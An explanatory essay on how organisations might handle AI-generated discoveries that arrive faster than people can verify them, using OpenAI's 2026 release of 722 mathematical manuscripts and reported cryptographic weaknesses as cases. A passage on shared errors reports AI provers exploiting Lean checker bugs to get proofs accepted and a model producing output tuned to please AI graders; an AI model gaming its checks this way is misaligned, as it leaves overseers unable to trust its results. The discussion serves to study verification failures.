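# Whether to Withhold AI Discoveries That Arrive Faster Than People Can Check Them

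## What are the choices when discoveries arrive faster than people can check them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce results in mathematics and the sciences faster than qualified people can verify them. An organisation that runs such a system may hold many findings before anyone knows whether they are right or how others would use them. It can publish them, withhold them for a while, release some or destroy them, and people disagree about which it should do.

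OpenAI was in this position in the autumn of 2026, when one of its unreleased models had produced papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. The company published them on October 6. The next day, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. A computer had already checked this proof, but Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI system's help. A company with several hundred such papers can hardly expect its own staff to have read them all.

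A result is an AI discovery, such as a proof, a design, a software flaw or a candidate drug. A batch is a large number of results that one organisation obtains in a short time. Checking capacity is the number of results that qualified people and their tools can verify in a given time. The difficulty begins when batches arrive faster than this capacity can handle. Suppose a model produces 100 results a month and qualified people can check 20. The backlog grows by 80 a month and will not clear unless the model slows down or checking speeds up.

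Mathematics is the clearest case but probably not the hardest. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that the bottleneck in research has moved from generating ideas to verifying them, and notes that verification differs by field. A biologist may need laboratory tests and a medical researcher may need a clinical trial, and neither gets much faster when a computer proposes more candidates. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, including Cory-Wright, warned in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2025) that an abundance of unverified hypotheses could hinder science.

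### Correctness and consequences

The holder of a batch doesn't know the correctness or the consequences of its results. Correctness is whether a result is true or works as stated. Consequences are what happens once others know the result and can use it. The holder can learn surprisingly little about one from knowing the other.

A result can be dangerous because it is correct, since an attacker has no use for a method that fails. In December 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The companies did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they kept their methods private.

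A result can also be wrong and harmless. Four days after OpenAI's mathematical release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and another fourteen that had needed repairs in *On mass-produced math*. They regarded this as normal for frontier research. A false proof in this collection could waste a specialist's week but do little other harm, because Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications even for the true results.

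The other two combinations also exist. Many theorems are true but have no practical use, and a drug that does not work as its designer claims can hurt the people who take it.

Checking whether a discovery is correct may therefore teach its holder nothing about its consequences. The two questions also call for different experts. A number theorist can judge whether an argument holds, but predicting what would happen if it got out takes someone who knows how banks and governments protect their data. Sometimes the question of consequences is the easier one to start with. A claim to have broken a widely used cipher is alarming from its title alone, before anyone has confirmed it. But when nobody understands a result, its consequences are unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume there are none. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would find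 uses for them, some of practical value.

### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the work of checking that a result is correct. An ordinary proof is written for experts and omits many steps that they can fill in themselves. A formal proof includes every step, written in a language so strict that a program can check each one against the rules of logic and already checked theorems. Lean is the name of both a programming language for writing such proofs and the program that checks them. If a writer cannot yet justify a step, they can put the word "sorry" in its place, and Lean will record the gap and continue checking. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported a "sorry" count of zero for an earlier set of OpenAI's results, meaning that the proofs contained no such gaps.

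The formal proof and the paper are separate documents and may have different authors. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for that earlier set, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each, which is a file that Lean can check. A reader may therefore find a manuscript hopeless and still have good reason to believe its theorem.

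Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but people have to check whether that statement says what mathematicians meant by the original problem. This check can be quick. One of the October papers runs to 199 pages and restricts where the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, can equal zero. Its formal statement takes up nine lines and relies on a standard definition, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for trickery. By their count, 42 per cent of the results had a complete certificate, but as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

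A formal proof doesn't give anyone understanding either. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a much stronger claim than the Riemann Hypothesis that also covers relatives of the zeta function. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without stopping. The thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard that October recommended, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), that formal proof should supplement existing mathematical practice, with experts in each subject guiding the work. That seems right. Outside mathematics and parts of computing, there is often nothing comparable to Lean; for example, no program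 can certify that a drug is safe.

### Four choices, and which of them the holder can take back

An organisation with a batch on its hands can do one of four things.

1. It can publish everything at once, checked or unchecked.
2. It can delay. This means withholding the whole batch, that is, keeping it from the public while preserving it, until some date arrives or some condition is met.
3. It can release the batch in part or in stages. In a partial release the holder publishes some results, or some facts about a result, and keeps back the rest. In staged disclosure it plans a series of steps, each with its own date or condition, that bring the results to wider audiences or reveal them in more detail.
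4. It can discard the batch, destroying the results so that it can no longer recover them itself.

An author can withdraw a published paper but cannot recall the copies or make readers forget the idea. A holder who publishes first and checks later can still repair most mistakes about whether a discovery is correct, but hardly any about its consequences. If a proof turns out to be false, withdrawing it fixes nearly all of the problem, because readers learn not to rely on it. But withdrawing a working method of attack does almost nothing, because the people likely to misuse it already have it and know that it works.

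The second kind of mistake looks unlikely in mathematics, and the main advisory body there favours prompt release. This body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), consists of nine academics who advise AI companies without pay. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) urges companies to release significant results as soon as possible, including those that nobody yet understands, on the condition that they supply formal proofs as far as they can and help pay for the work of understanding the results.

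Delay is the choice that a holder can reverse at any time, by publishing. Its main benefit is what economists call option value, the value of keeping a decision open until more is known. The holder gains this benefit only if it learns something while it waits. A company that locks up a batch of discoveries and assigns nobody to examine it will know as little in a year as it does today. Delay also can't be fully reversed, because people who could have used the results in the meantime have lost that time. Others can also end the delay by stealing the files or by finding the same thing independently, which is known as rediscovery.

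The holder can also publish some results and withhold the rest. It can't take back what it has published, but it can still decide what to do with the remainder. Even announcing that a result exists reveals something irreversibly. Since the December announcement, anybody can know that some widely used cryptography has a mathematical weakness, although neither company has published its methods or exactly when it made the discoveries. A batch may also be hard to divide cleanly. One of OpenAI's October papers concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any procedure can decide, for every equation of a certain type, if it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so withholding those two would have left the published proof incomplete.

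Discarding a discovery is as final as publishing it. It protects against theft and against the holder later changing their mind, but it throws away every good use along with the bad ones. It also leaves in place any weakness the discovery revealed. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government lie in the underlying mathematics and, as the companies put it, "have always existed". Had the companies deleted their findings and told no one, someone else could still have found the weaknesses, and the government would have had no warning from them.

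### Keeping back a result and keeping back the model

A company can withhold a result, the AI model that produced it, or both. A result is a fixed piece of information, but a model can produce more results, including ones its makers never thought to look for.

In October OpenAI published the results but did not release the model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* described the model as internal and said the company was still working toward releasing it responsibly. Both companies restricted access to their findings about the cryptographic weaknesses and separately tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models so that customers could not use them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

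Those safeguards matter because withholding a result achieves little if anyone can buy access to the model that found it. OpenAI estimates that the average result in the October release took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service the company sells. Leech and colleagues put the cost, very roughly, at between $100 and $1,000. If such a model were on open sale, a stranger who asked it the right question could find a withheld result of similar difficulty in an afternoon. Asking the right question is some obstacle, since the model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. But a partial release that names the problem removes much of that obstacle. The same problem weakens the fourth choice, discarding the result, since a company that deletes a proof but keeps the model can probably find the proof again.

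Companies have also drawn objections for publishing a model's output while withholding the model itself. AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If the companies agreed, batches of this kind would not arise, and none of the four choices would be needed. OpenAI answers that it evaluates its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields. In the cryptographic case, the two companies give a stronger reason. They say they want to learn what a model can do before they release it, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. That argument is persuasive where a released model might help a criminal find the same weakness. It is less persuasive for pure mathematics, because people are no less safe if they don't know that a model can prove a certain theorem.

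### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, nearly every mathematical discovery came from someone who had checked it. Under the norm AGMAI describes, a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. People could not produce results much faster than they could be checked, because the same people did both. AI models can now produce results that no person has checked. OpenAI began training a new model on August 28, 2026, and by September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics.

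Two cases from 2026, OpenAI's handling of those results and the cryptographic weaknesses, turned a theoretical question into a practical one. They are difficult in nearly opposite ways. The mathematics showed little sign of danger, but there was a great deal of it that nobody had read. The two companies were certain that the cryptographic weaknesses were real, and had to decide whom to tell, how much and when.

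## What can checking establish, and how fast?

When a company says that it has checked a result, it may mean any of four things:

1. Every step of the argument is valid.
2. The argument proves the statement that people had in mind.
3. At least one person understands why the result holds.
4. Someone knows what others could do with it.

A result can pass any one of these checks and fail the next, so a holder needs to know which checks it has done before deciding what to release.

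### Valid steps and the right statement

Lean checks the steps of a formal proof with a small core program called the kernel. Few checks in any science are as reliable, but in the summer of 2026 several people found flaws in it. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file had no gaps marked "sorry", but it relied on a bug in the kernel, so it did not disprove the conjecture. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The developers acknowledge in their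 release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in Lean outside the kernel. Lean had two ways to compute what remains when a program cuts a tiny slice from a text at an extremely distant position. One gave an empty text and the other gave the whole text. The company's researchers combined the two answers into a contradiction, and since anything follows from a contradiction, they could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem almost at once. A careful reader would have caught the false proof, because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof and this list had an extra item.

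A holder can guard against most such tricks by using the latest version of Lean, reading the list of assumptions, and running the proof through a second checker written by other people. After that, the holder can reasonably treat the steps as settled.

It is much less certain that the formal statement is the right one. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described how a project on prime numbers proved the wrong inequality. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, supplied the formal proof very quickly. But Lean drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another, so the formal statement contained *n* to the power 1 instead of *n* to the power 3/2. An AI coding assistant had drafted the statement, and Tao suspected that he had not read it carefully enough, because it looked right and Lean reported no error. He added that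 a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy.

This was a minor delay for Tao, because someone would have noticed the mistake when trying to use the inequality later in the project. A batch of unrelated theorems has less protection, because a theorem that is about something other than what was intended can go unnoticed if nobody builds on it.

Mistakes of this sort are common in the problem collections that developers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five such collections and their variants, and got 4,833 warnings. These include false alarms and duplicates, so they don't give an error rate, but in 398 cases the software could certify the fault, for instance by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false. Some statements had lost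 a condition in translation from English to Lean. Others had conditions that contradicted one another, so the theorem applied to nothing and was trivial to prove. Mathematicians would presumably check the statement of a famous conjecture more carefully than that of an exercise, but the exercises may be the better guide to the less famous results in a large batch.

### Understanding and consequences

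Even a correct proof of the right statement may not show anyone why the statement is true. Buzzard (2025), in *Discussion*, opened an online thread about AI-written proofs in which Tao explained what people gain from finding a proof themselves. They learn from trying strategies that fail and from comparing their ideas with earlier work, and some of what they learn shapes how they write the paper. A machine-generated proof can lack these lessons even if it passes every test.

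In the same thread, the mathematician Emily Riehl defended a proposal that AI-written text should count as a proof only if it comes with a formal version. Riehl knew this was a stricter standard than mathematicians apply to one another. The justification is that human proofs are more reliable than they look on the page. The author can often supply a missing argument, and when a proof contains a mistake, the theorem is often true anyway. Readers don't have the same reason to trust a proof with a gap when no person has thought it through.

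Understanding can also come long before certainty. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He believed he had fixed the problems in the first version, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a formal check was complete in November 2026. Helfgott presumably understood his argument throughout those thirteen years, while other mathematicians had to decide how far to rely on it.

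None of this shows what a discovery's consequences would be, and checking for those has no natural end. A proof checker finishes with a yes or a no, but people searching for possible misuses stop when they run out of time or ideas, and the most they can then report is that they haven't found one.

### How long a check takes

Fields differ enormously in how long it takes to confirm that a result is correct. The times here are only rough.

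| Kind of result | How people check it | Time | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | Minutes to hours | Whether the statement is the right one |
| Ordinary proof | Specialists read it | Weeks to years | Slips that the readers missed |
| Physics calculation | An expert repeats it | A day to several days | Whether the assumptions fit the real world |
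| Software flaw | A tester triggers it on a copy of the program | Hours to days | How many other systems have the same flaw |
| New material | A laboratory makes a sample and measures it | Weeks to months | Whether a factory can make it and how long it lasts |
| Drug | Laboratory tests, then trials in people | Years | Rare or late side effects |

A computer can check a proof or a program at full speed because everything it needs to check is already there. A drug acts on bodies, so if a side effect takes two years to appear, a trial has to last at least that long to detect it.

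Physics lies somewhere between. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. One problem adapted a calculation that a member of the team had already published, and it still took him about a day. The team estimated that other experts would need several days. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems for AI systems, cautions that numerical agreement alone does not make an analytical argument valid.

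The time in the table's first row excludes writing the formal proof, which was the slow part until 2026. In the 2025 thread, the researcher Jason Rute objected to Riehl's proposal because a Lean proof was a very high bar in many areas of mathematics. AI systems have since made this easier by translating ordinary proofs into Lean, which specialists call autoformalisation. But Quanta Magazine reports that a May 2026 paper in which Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks was full of errors. In early September, a large group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines, and experts accepted the work. By November 9, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.

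That month a startup called Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages and which no one person had fully understood. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all of them minor and correctable. Mathematicians had evidently been right to trust the theorem, but a machine quickly found errors that they had missed in decades of reading.

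### What happens to a backlog when new batches arrive

A holder can estimate how long a batch will take to check from the number of results waiting, the number of teams available and the time each result needs. Suppose that 40 expert teams divide up the 372 results that OpenAI published in October, and that a team needs six weeks to check each one. The average team would have 9.3 results, which would take about 56 weeks. But if each result goes to a single team, twelve teams would have ten results to check, and the batch would take 60 weeks.

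A wait of about a year might be tolerable if no more results arrived in the meantime. But suppose a new batch of the same size arrives every 26 weeks. The 40 teams can check about 173 results in that time, leaving 199 of every 372 unchecked. After two years the backlog is nearly 800. The last result to be checked from the fourth batch waits about 145 weeks, or nearly three years. To keep up, the organisers would need 86 teams, or each team would have to check a result in less than three weeks instead of six.

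This lends some support to the warning from Cornelio and colleagues, who wanted AI-assisted discovery to rest on rigorous and transparent verification. By June 2026 journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The declaration, which came out of a workshop in Leiden, recommends extra scrutiny for AI proofs because their errors tend to be subtle. That is sensible advice, but spending more time on each paper makes the queue longer.

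Autoformalisation greatly reduces the time needed to check that theorems are true, but hardly affects other kinds of checking. Suppose each of the 372 papers came with a formal proof, and a team could confirm in one day that a paper's formal statement was the right one. The same 40 teams would finish in two working weeks. They would then know that the theorems were true, but learning why would still take them about 56 weeks of reading.

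A holder who worries about misuse will want people to examine the most dangerous results first, but identifying those requires at least a quick look at every result. In a large batch, that look has to be some kind of screen.

### What gets through a screen

A screen is a fast check that sorts results into those that pass and those that need a closer look. It can mistakenly pass a bad result or stop a good one.

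If 50 of 1,000 results are wrong, a screen that catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2 per cent of the right ones will stop 45 wrong results and let 5 through. It will also reject 19 of the 950 right results and pass 931. Of the 936 results that pass, 5 are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Stopped | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

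This is a good screen. It has cut the share of wrong results from one in 20 to about one in 187, and people have only 64 results to examine closely, of which 19 are correct. If a few false theorems get into print, their authors can withdraw them.

Suppose the same screen is used to look for danger, and only one of the 1,000 results is dangerous. The screen has a 90 per cent chance of catching it, but also stops 2 per cent of the 999 harmless results, or about 20. Reviewers therefore receive roughly 21 results, at most one of them dangerous, and they may not recognise it. After a few such batches, they may well start to assume that every alarm is false.

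The larger problem is the 10 per cent chance that the screen misses a dangerous result. Over ten batches like this one, a holder that published everything the screen passed would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, chance of releasing at least one dangerous result, which it could not take back. The 90 per cent figure is also optimistic. Developers can test how well a screen catches wrong proofs by using proofs they know to be wrong, but they have far fewer examples of dangerous discoveries to test it on.

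A stricter screen helps only if experts have time to review the false alarms. If the holder tunes the screen to catch 99 per cent of dangerous results and it then stops 20 per cent of harmless ones, about 200 harmless results from each batch will go to expert review. At six weeks each, these reviews would occupy 40 teams for 30 weeks.

### AI systems as checkers

The obvious remedy is to have AI systems check these batches as well as produce them. This works best where something outside the model can determine whether the answer is correct. In autoformalisation, for example, the AI writes the formal proof and the proof assistant's kernel checks whether it is valid.

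AI can also help check whether formal statements match what people meant. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted an AI-written formal statement only if Lean could process it and two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Google, both considered it faithful. In a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5 per cent of the time. It rarely accepted an unfaithful statement but rejected some faithful ones. For a holder, wrongly rejecting a statement is better than wrongly accepting one, because a person can recheck a rejected statement, but nobody may ever look again at an accepted one.

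In physics, the models are now good enough to expose errors in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues graded each agent on its final answers. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score was lower at first, but when the team and its experts rechecked several answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After they corrected these errors, the model's answers turned out to be right.

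Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They asked physicists to review questions that a leading model appeared to have answered wrongly. In three collections that draw on existing exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 apparent failures came from a faulty question, answer key or grading program, and the other four were the model's errors. In one case the software gave no credit for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is equal.

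These studies make it hard to treat expert opinion as a fixed standard for judging machines. When a strong model disagrees with a specialist about a calculation with a definite answer, the specialist's work is now worth checking.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' research judgement by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. No answer key exists for this, so the study relied on experienced researchers, who scored proposals on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had put one proposal at least two points ahead of the other on a five-point scale. Even on these clear cases, they estimated that another researcher would agree only 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and most models did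 little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. The comparison may also overstate the researchers' ability, because they had a chance to discuss the proposals. Still, skill at problems with definite answers evidently does not ensure good judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although its apparent failures in physics had often turned out to be somebody else's mistake.

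Judging the consequences of a discovery looks much more like judging a research proposal than solving a physics problem, because experts disagree and the facts that would settle the argument lie in the future. A holder therefore has good reason to let AI systems do most of the correctness checking, but much weaker reason to let them decide what is safe to publish. They can still help by warning of dangers that people have overlooked, even if most of their warnings are wrong.

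### When the author and the checker make the same mistakes

A second screen can catch wrong results that the first missed, but only if it has different weaknesses. In the earlier example, 5 of the 50 wrong results got through. If a second screen also catches 90 per cent of wrong results, and its mistakes are independent of the first screen's, it will let through 0.5 of those 5 on average. If it has exactly the same weaknesses, all 5 will get through again. The holder sees two passes in both cases, so it can't tell from them whether the screens share the same weaknesses.

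AI authors and AI checkers may share blind spots because they are copies of one model, or different models that learned from the same books and papers. If a textbook contains a mistake, both may have learned it. Re-examining disagreements between a model and an answer key, as both physics studies did, can't reveal mistakes that the two share. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. This could have led to shared errors that went unnoticed, though nobody has shown that it did.

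Training can make a checker's approval less reliable. Developers often train a model by rewarding it when a checker accepts its work, which rewards fooling the checker as much as being right. This training removes the mistakes the checker catches and leaves the ones it can't detect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three proofs by an AI prover called DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that Lean seemed to accept only because of a bug. They expect provers trained this way to find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. That is one writer's impression, but a holder who relies on AI graders should take the possibility seriously.

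Even checkers written by different people can fail on the same proof. The kernel bug of July 2026 did not affect nanoda, an independent program for checking Lean proofs. But nanoda had its own bug, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Lean's developers have since promised to invest in more independent checkers. AI is also helping to find such faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin discovered that July using GPT-5.6 Sol.

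To deal with shared errors, a holder can use checkers from different companies, as Zhang and colleagues did. It can also slip known errors into a batch to see how many the checkers catch, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A third option is to have people examine a random sample of the results that passed. This is a good way to discover that a screen works badly, because if a tenth of the passed results were wrong, specialists who read 100 of them would almost certainly notice. But a sample can easily miss rare errors. If 5 of 936 passed results were wrong, a sample of 100 would have only a 43 per cent chance of including any of them, and if only one dangerous result had passed, the chance of including it would be about one in ten.

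## What happened when OpenAI held back and then released hundreds of mathematical results?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced more than 100 mathematical results without giving details, so nobody outside the company could check them. Many mathematicians already distrusted the AI companies. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real aim, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by September 22, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026).

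In its September 21 announcement, OpenAI credited the model behind the 100 or more results with also resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company wrote that the pace had surprised its mathematicians, and that its staff had been discussing how to tell others in the field so they could prepare. OpenAI wanted advice on how to release the results, and did not cite fear of misuse as a reason for holding them.

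That advice came from AGMAI, which announced itself the same day. OpenAI had first approached some of its members about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they formed an independent group instead and invited others to join. Martin Hairer, one of the nine members and a signatory of the Fields medallists' statement, wrote the next day to answer suspicions about OpenAI's role. He said nobody from OpenAI took part in the group's conversations and members had accepted no limits on what they could say in public, apart from confidentiality. He admitted that nine people could not represent all mathematicians and that the companies could ignore the group or use it for publicity. But he thought mathematicians who refused to say how a release should be done could hardly complain about it afterwards. Jerome Buzzi, a reader, replied that the companies could easily have hired academics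 to teach them academic standards if they had been at all interested.

### The recommendations and what OpenAI did with them

AGMAI used an online form to ask mathematicians what it would mean for a company to release mathematical results responsibly, with OpenAI's announcement as the example. More than 600 people replied, and on September 29 AGMAI published recommendations supported by "a clear plurality" of them. A plurality can be less than half, and people who fill in an open form are not a random sample. The recommendations probably reflect the most common views among mathematicians who chose to respond, which is more information than any company had before.

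AGMAI first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, then gave advice for those that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the usual preprint, peer review and talks to colleagues. It wrote a longer list for papers that nobody understands yet, and most of OpenAI's papers were of this kind. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice when it published on October 6.

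| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after its announcement and 7 days after the recommendations |
| Search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced each idea | Published papers with gaps in their citations, and promised to do better next time |
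| Rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper | Published many papers that are hard to follow, and promised to do better next time |
| Put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on the website GitHub, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of the computing used |
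| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and say how far each one has got | Supplied complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent of the results, and promised more |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Pay for the work of understanding the results, and let independent non-profit bodies distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

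OpenAI followed the advice on speed and made a fair start on formal proofs, but it did much less about readability and credit. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so OpenAI could easily have published more of the prompts.

Two of AGMAI's requests conflict, because a company that publishes quickly has less time to trace where each idea came from, and one week is short for 722 manuscripts. If formalising a proof would cause an unacceptable delay, AGMAI allowed the company to publish without the formal proof as long as it said so. AGMAI was less lenient about the writing. Its members believed that an AI model could already improve the papers a great deal, and they wanted companies to do this work themselves instead of leaving it to mathematicians.

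On October 24, mathematicians invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite OpenAI's papers and complete their citations (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *oai-math-revised*). They also asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each subject.

Understanding the results could cost far more than producing them. If each result cost $1,000 in computing, the top of the rough range that Leech and colleagues gave, all 372 cost about $372,000, excluding failed attempts. That would pay a few mathematicians for a year. If specialists need even two weeks to understand each result, they need 744 weeks, or about 14 years of one person's work. So AGMAI had good reason to ask OpenAI to pay. It also wanted OpenAI to have no say in which efforts got the money, so that the company could not steer how people understood its results. OpenAI promised workshops but did not say who would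 choose them.

### The results in numbers

The October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, about 9 per cent of those the model had tried. According to Leech and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27 per cent (about 100). Seventy-eight of the results are counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. The solved problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though AI systems drew up that list.

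These totals don't show how much each field received. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 of the papers under theoretical computer science. They cover 40 topics, including faster ways to multiply whole numbers and new limits on how well a computer can approximate the best solution to a problem. Several of these results could each have occupied specialists for months.

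The batch also grew while OpenAI was holding it. On September 21 the company had spoken of more than 100 problems, but it published more than three times as many. According to the file names, the paper on the Riemann zeta function dates from September 30, the day after AGMAI's recommendations, and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem from October 6, the day of the release. An outside group can hardly advise on particular results that are still arriving on the day of publication.

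The first errors appeared within a day. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one wrong sign (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The mistake invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed. If each of the 14 repaired proofs came from a separate manuscript, 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4 per cent) had needed withdrawal or repair by October 10.

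That figure surely underestimates the errors, because four days is not enough time to read most of the papers. OpenAI had warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and 58 per cent of the results had no complete Lean certificate. The eventual error rate could be several times higher, which would matter to anyone whose work relied on a flawed paper.

One of the three withdrawn manuscripts has September 18 in its file name. If the model wrote it that day, OpenAI had the paper for 18 days without noticing the problem, which became known one day after publication. In this one case, holding the paper back did not by itself get it checked.

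The sign error also suggests that a holder should first check the papers that others in the batch rely on, because a mistake in one of them can invalidate several. Four other papers in the release cite the one on the zeta function, but that paper has a Lean certificate, which makes a similar failure there unlikely.

### Fast, complete or slow

Most of the argument about the release concerned what should come with the papers and how quickly people could absorb them. AGMAI wanted OpenAI to publish quickly, to everyone at once, and with enough explanation for outsiders to follow. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that other researchers objected mainly to the model staying closed. A mathematician with access could ask the model to explain an obscure step, or try it on similar problems to find out where its method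 stops working, instead of having to work these things out from the finished paper.

Outsiders can test a model without the company releasing it to everyone. For the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems, the mathematicians who run it asked companies to package unreleased models so that the First Proof team could prompt them directly. Mohammed Abouzaid, a team member, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that otherwise "it's not clear what we're testing". OpenAI could have let an independent team run its October model on a sample of the 4,000 problems. This would have shown how typical the published successes were, though it would not have helped every reader.

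Another proposal is to release results more slowly. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin Chu, who publishes as tasmin, supports limiting how many papers one person may put out each year, an idea that Mario Pasquato has developed at greater length. Chu was writing about individual authors, before the September announcement, but a company could follow a similar rule. If OpenAI had released ten problems a week, the 372 would have taken 38 weeks, and mathematicians would have had time to work through each group of papers together in seminars and reading groups.

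But a slow release doesn't reduce the amount of reading. Mathematicians who have all 722 papers can still read ten a week in whatever order they like, whereas a company that releases ten a week chooses the order for them. The company would also have trouble with papers that depend on others scheduled for later release. The case for going slowly is weak for ordinary readers. It is stronger if releasing many solutions at once does damage that careful reading afterwards can't repair, as several of OpenAI's critics believe.

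### Whether companies should produce the proofs at all

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians, objected to the whole undertaking. AHM (2026) wrote on October 7 that mathematicians had not asked for this work and called the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power". It accused OpenAI of using AGMAI's legitimacy while ignoring AGMAI's first request, and it urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

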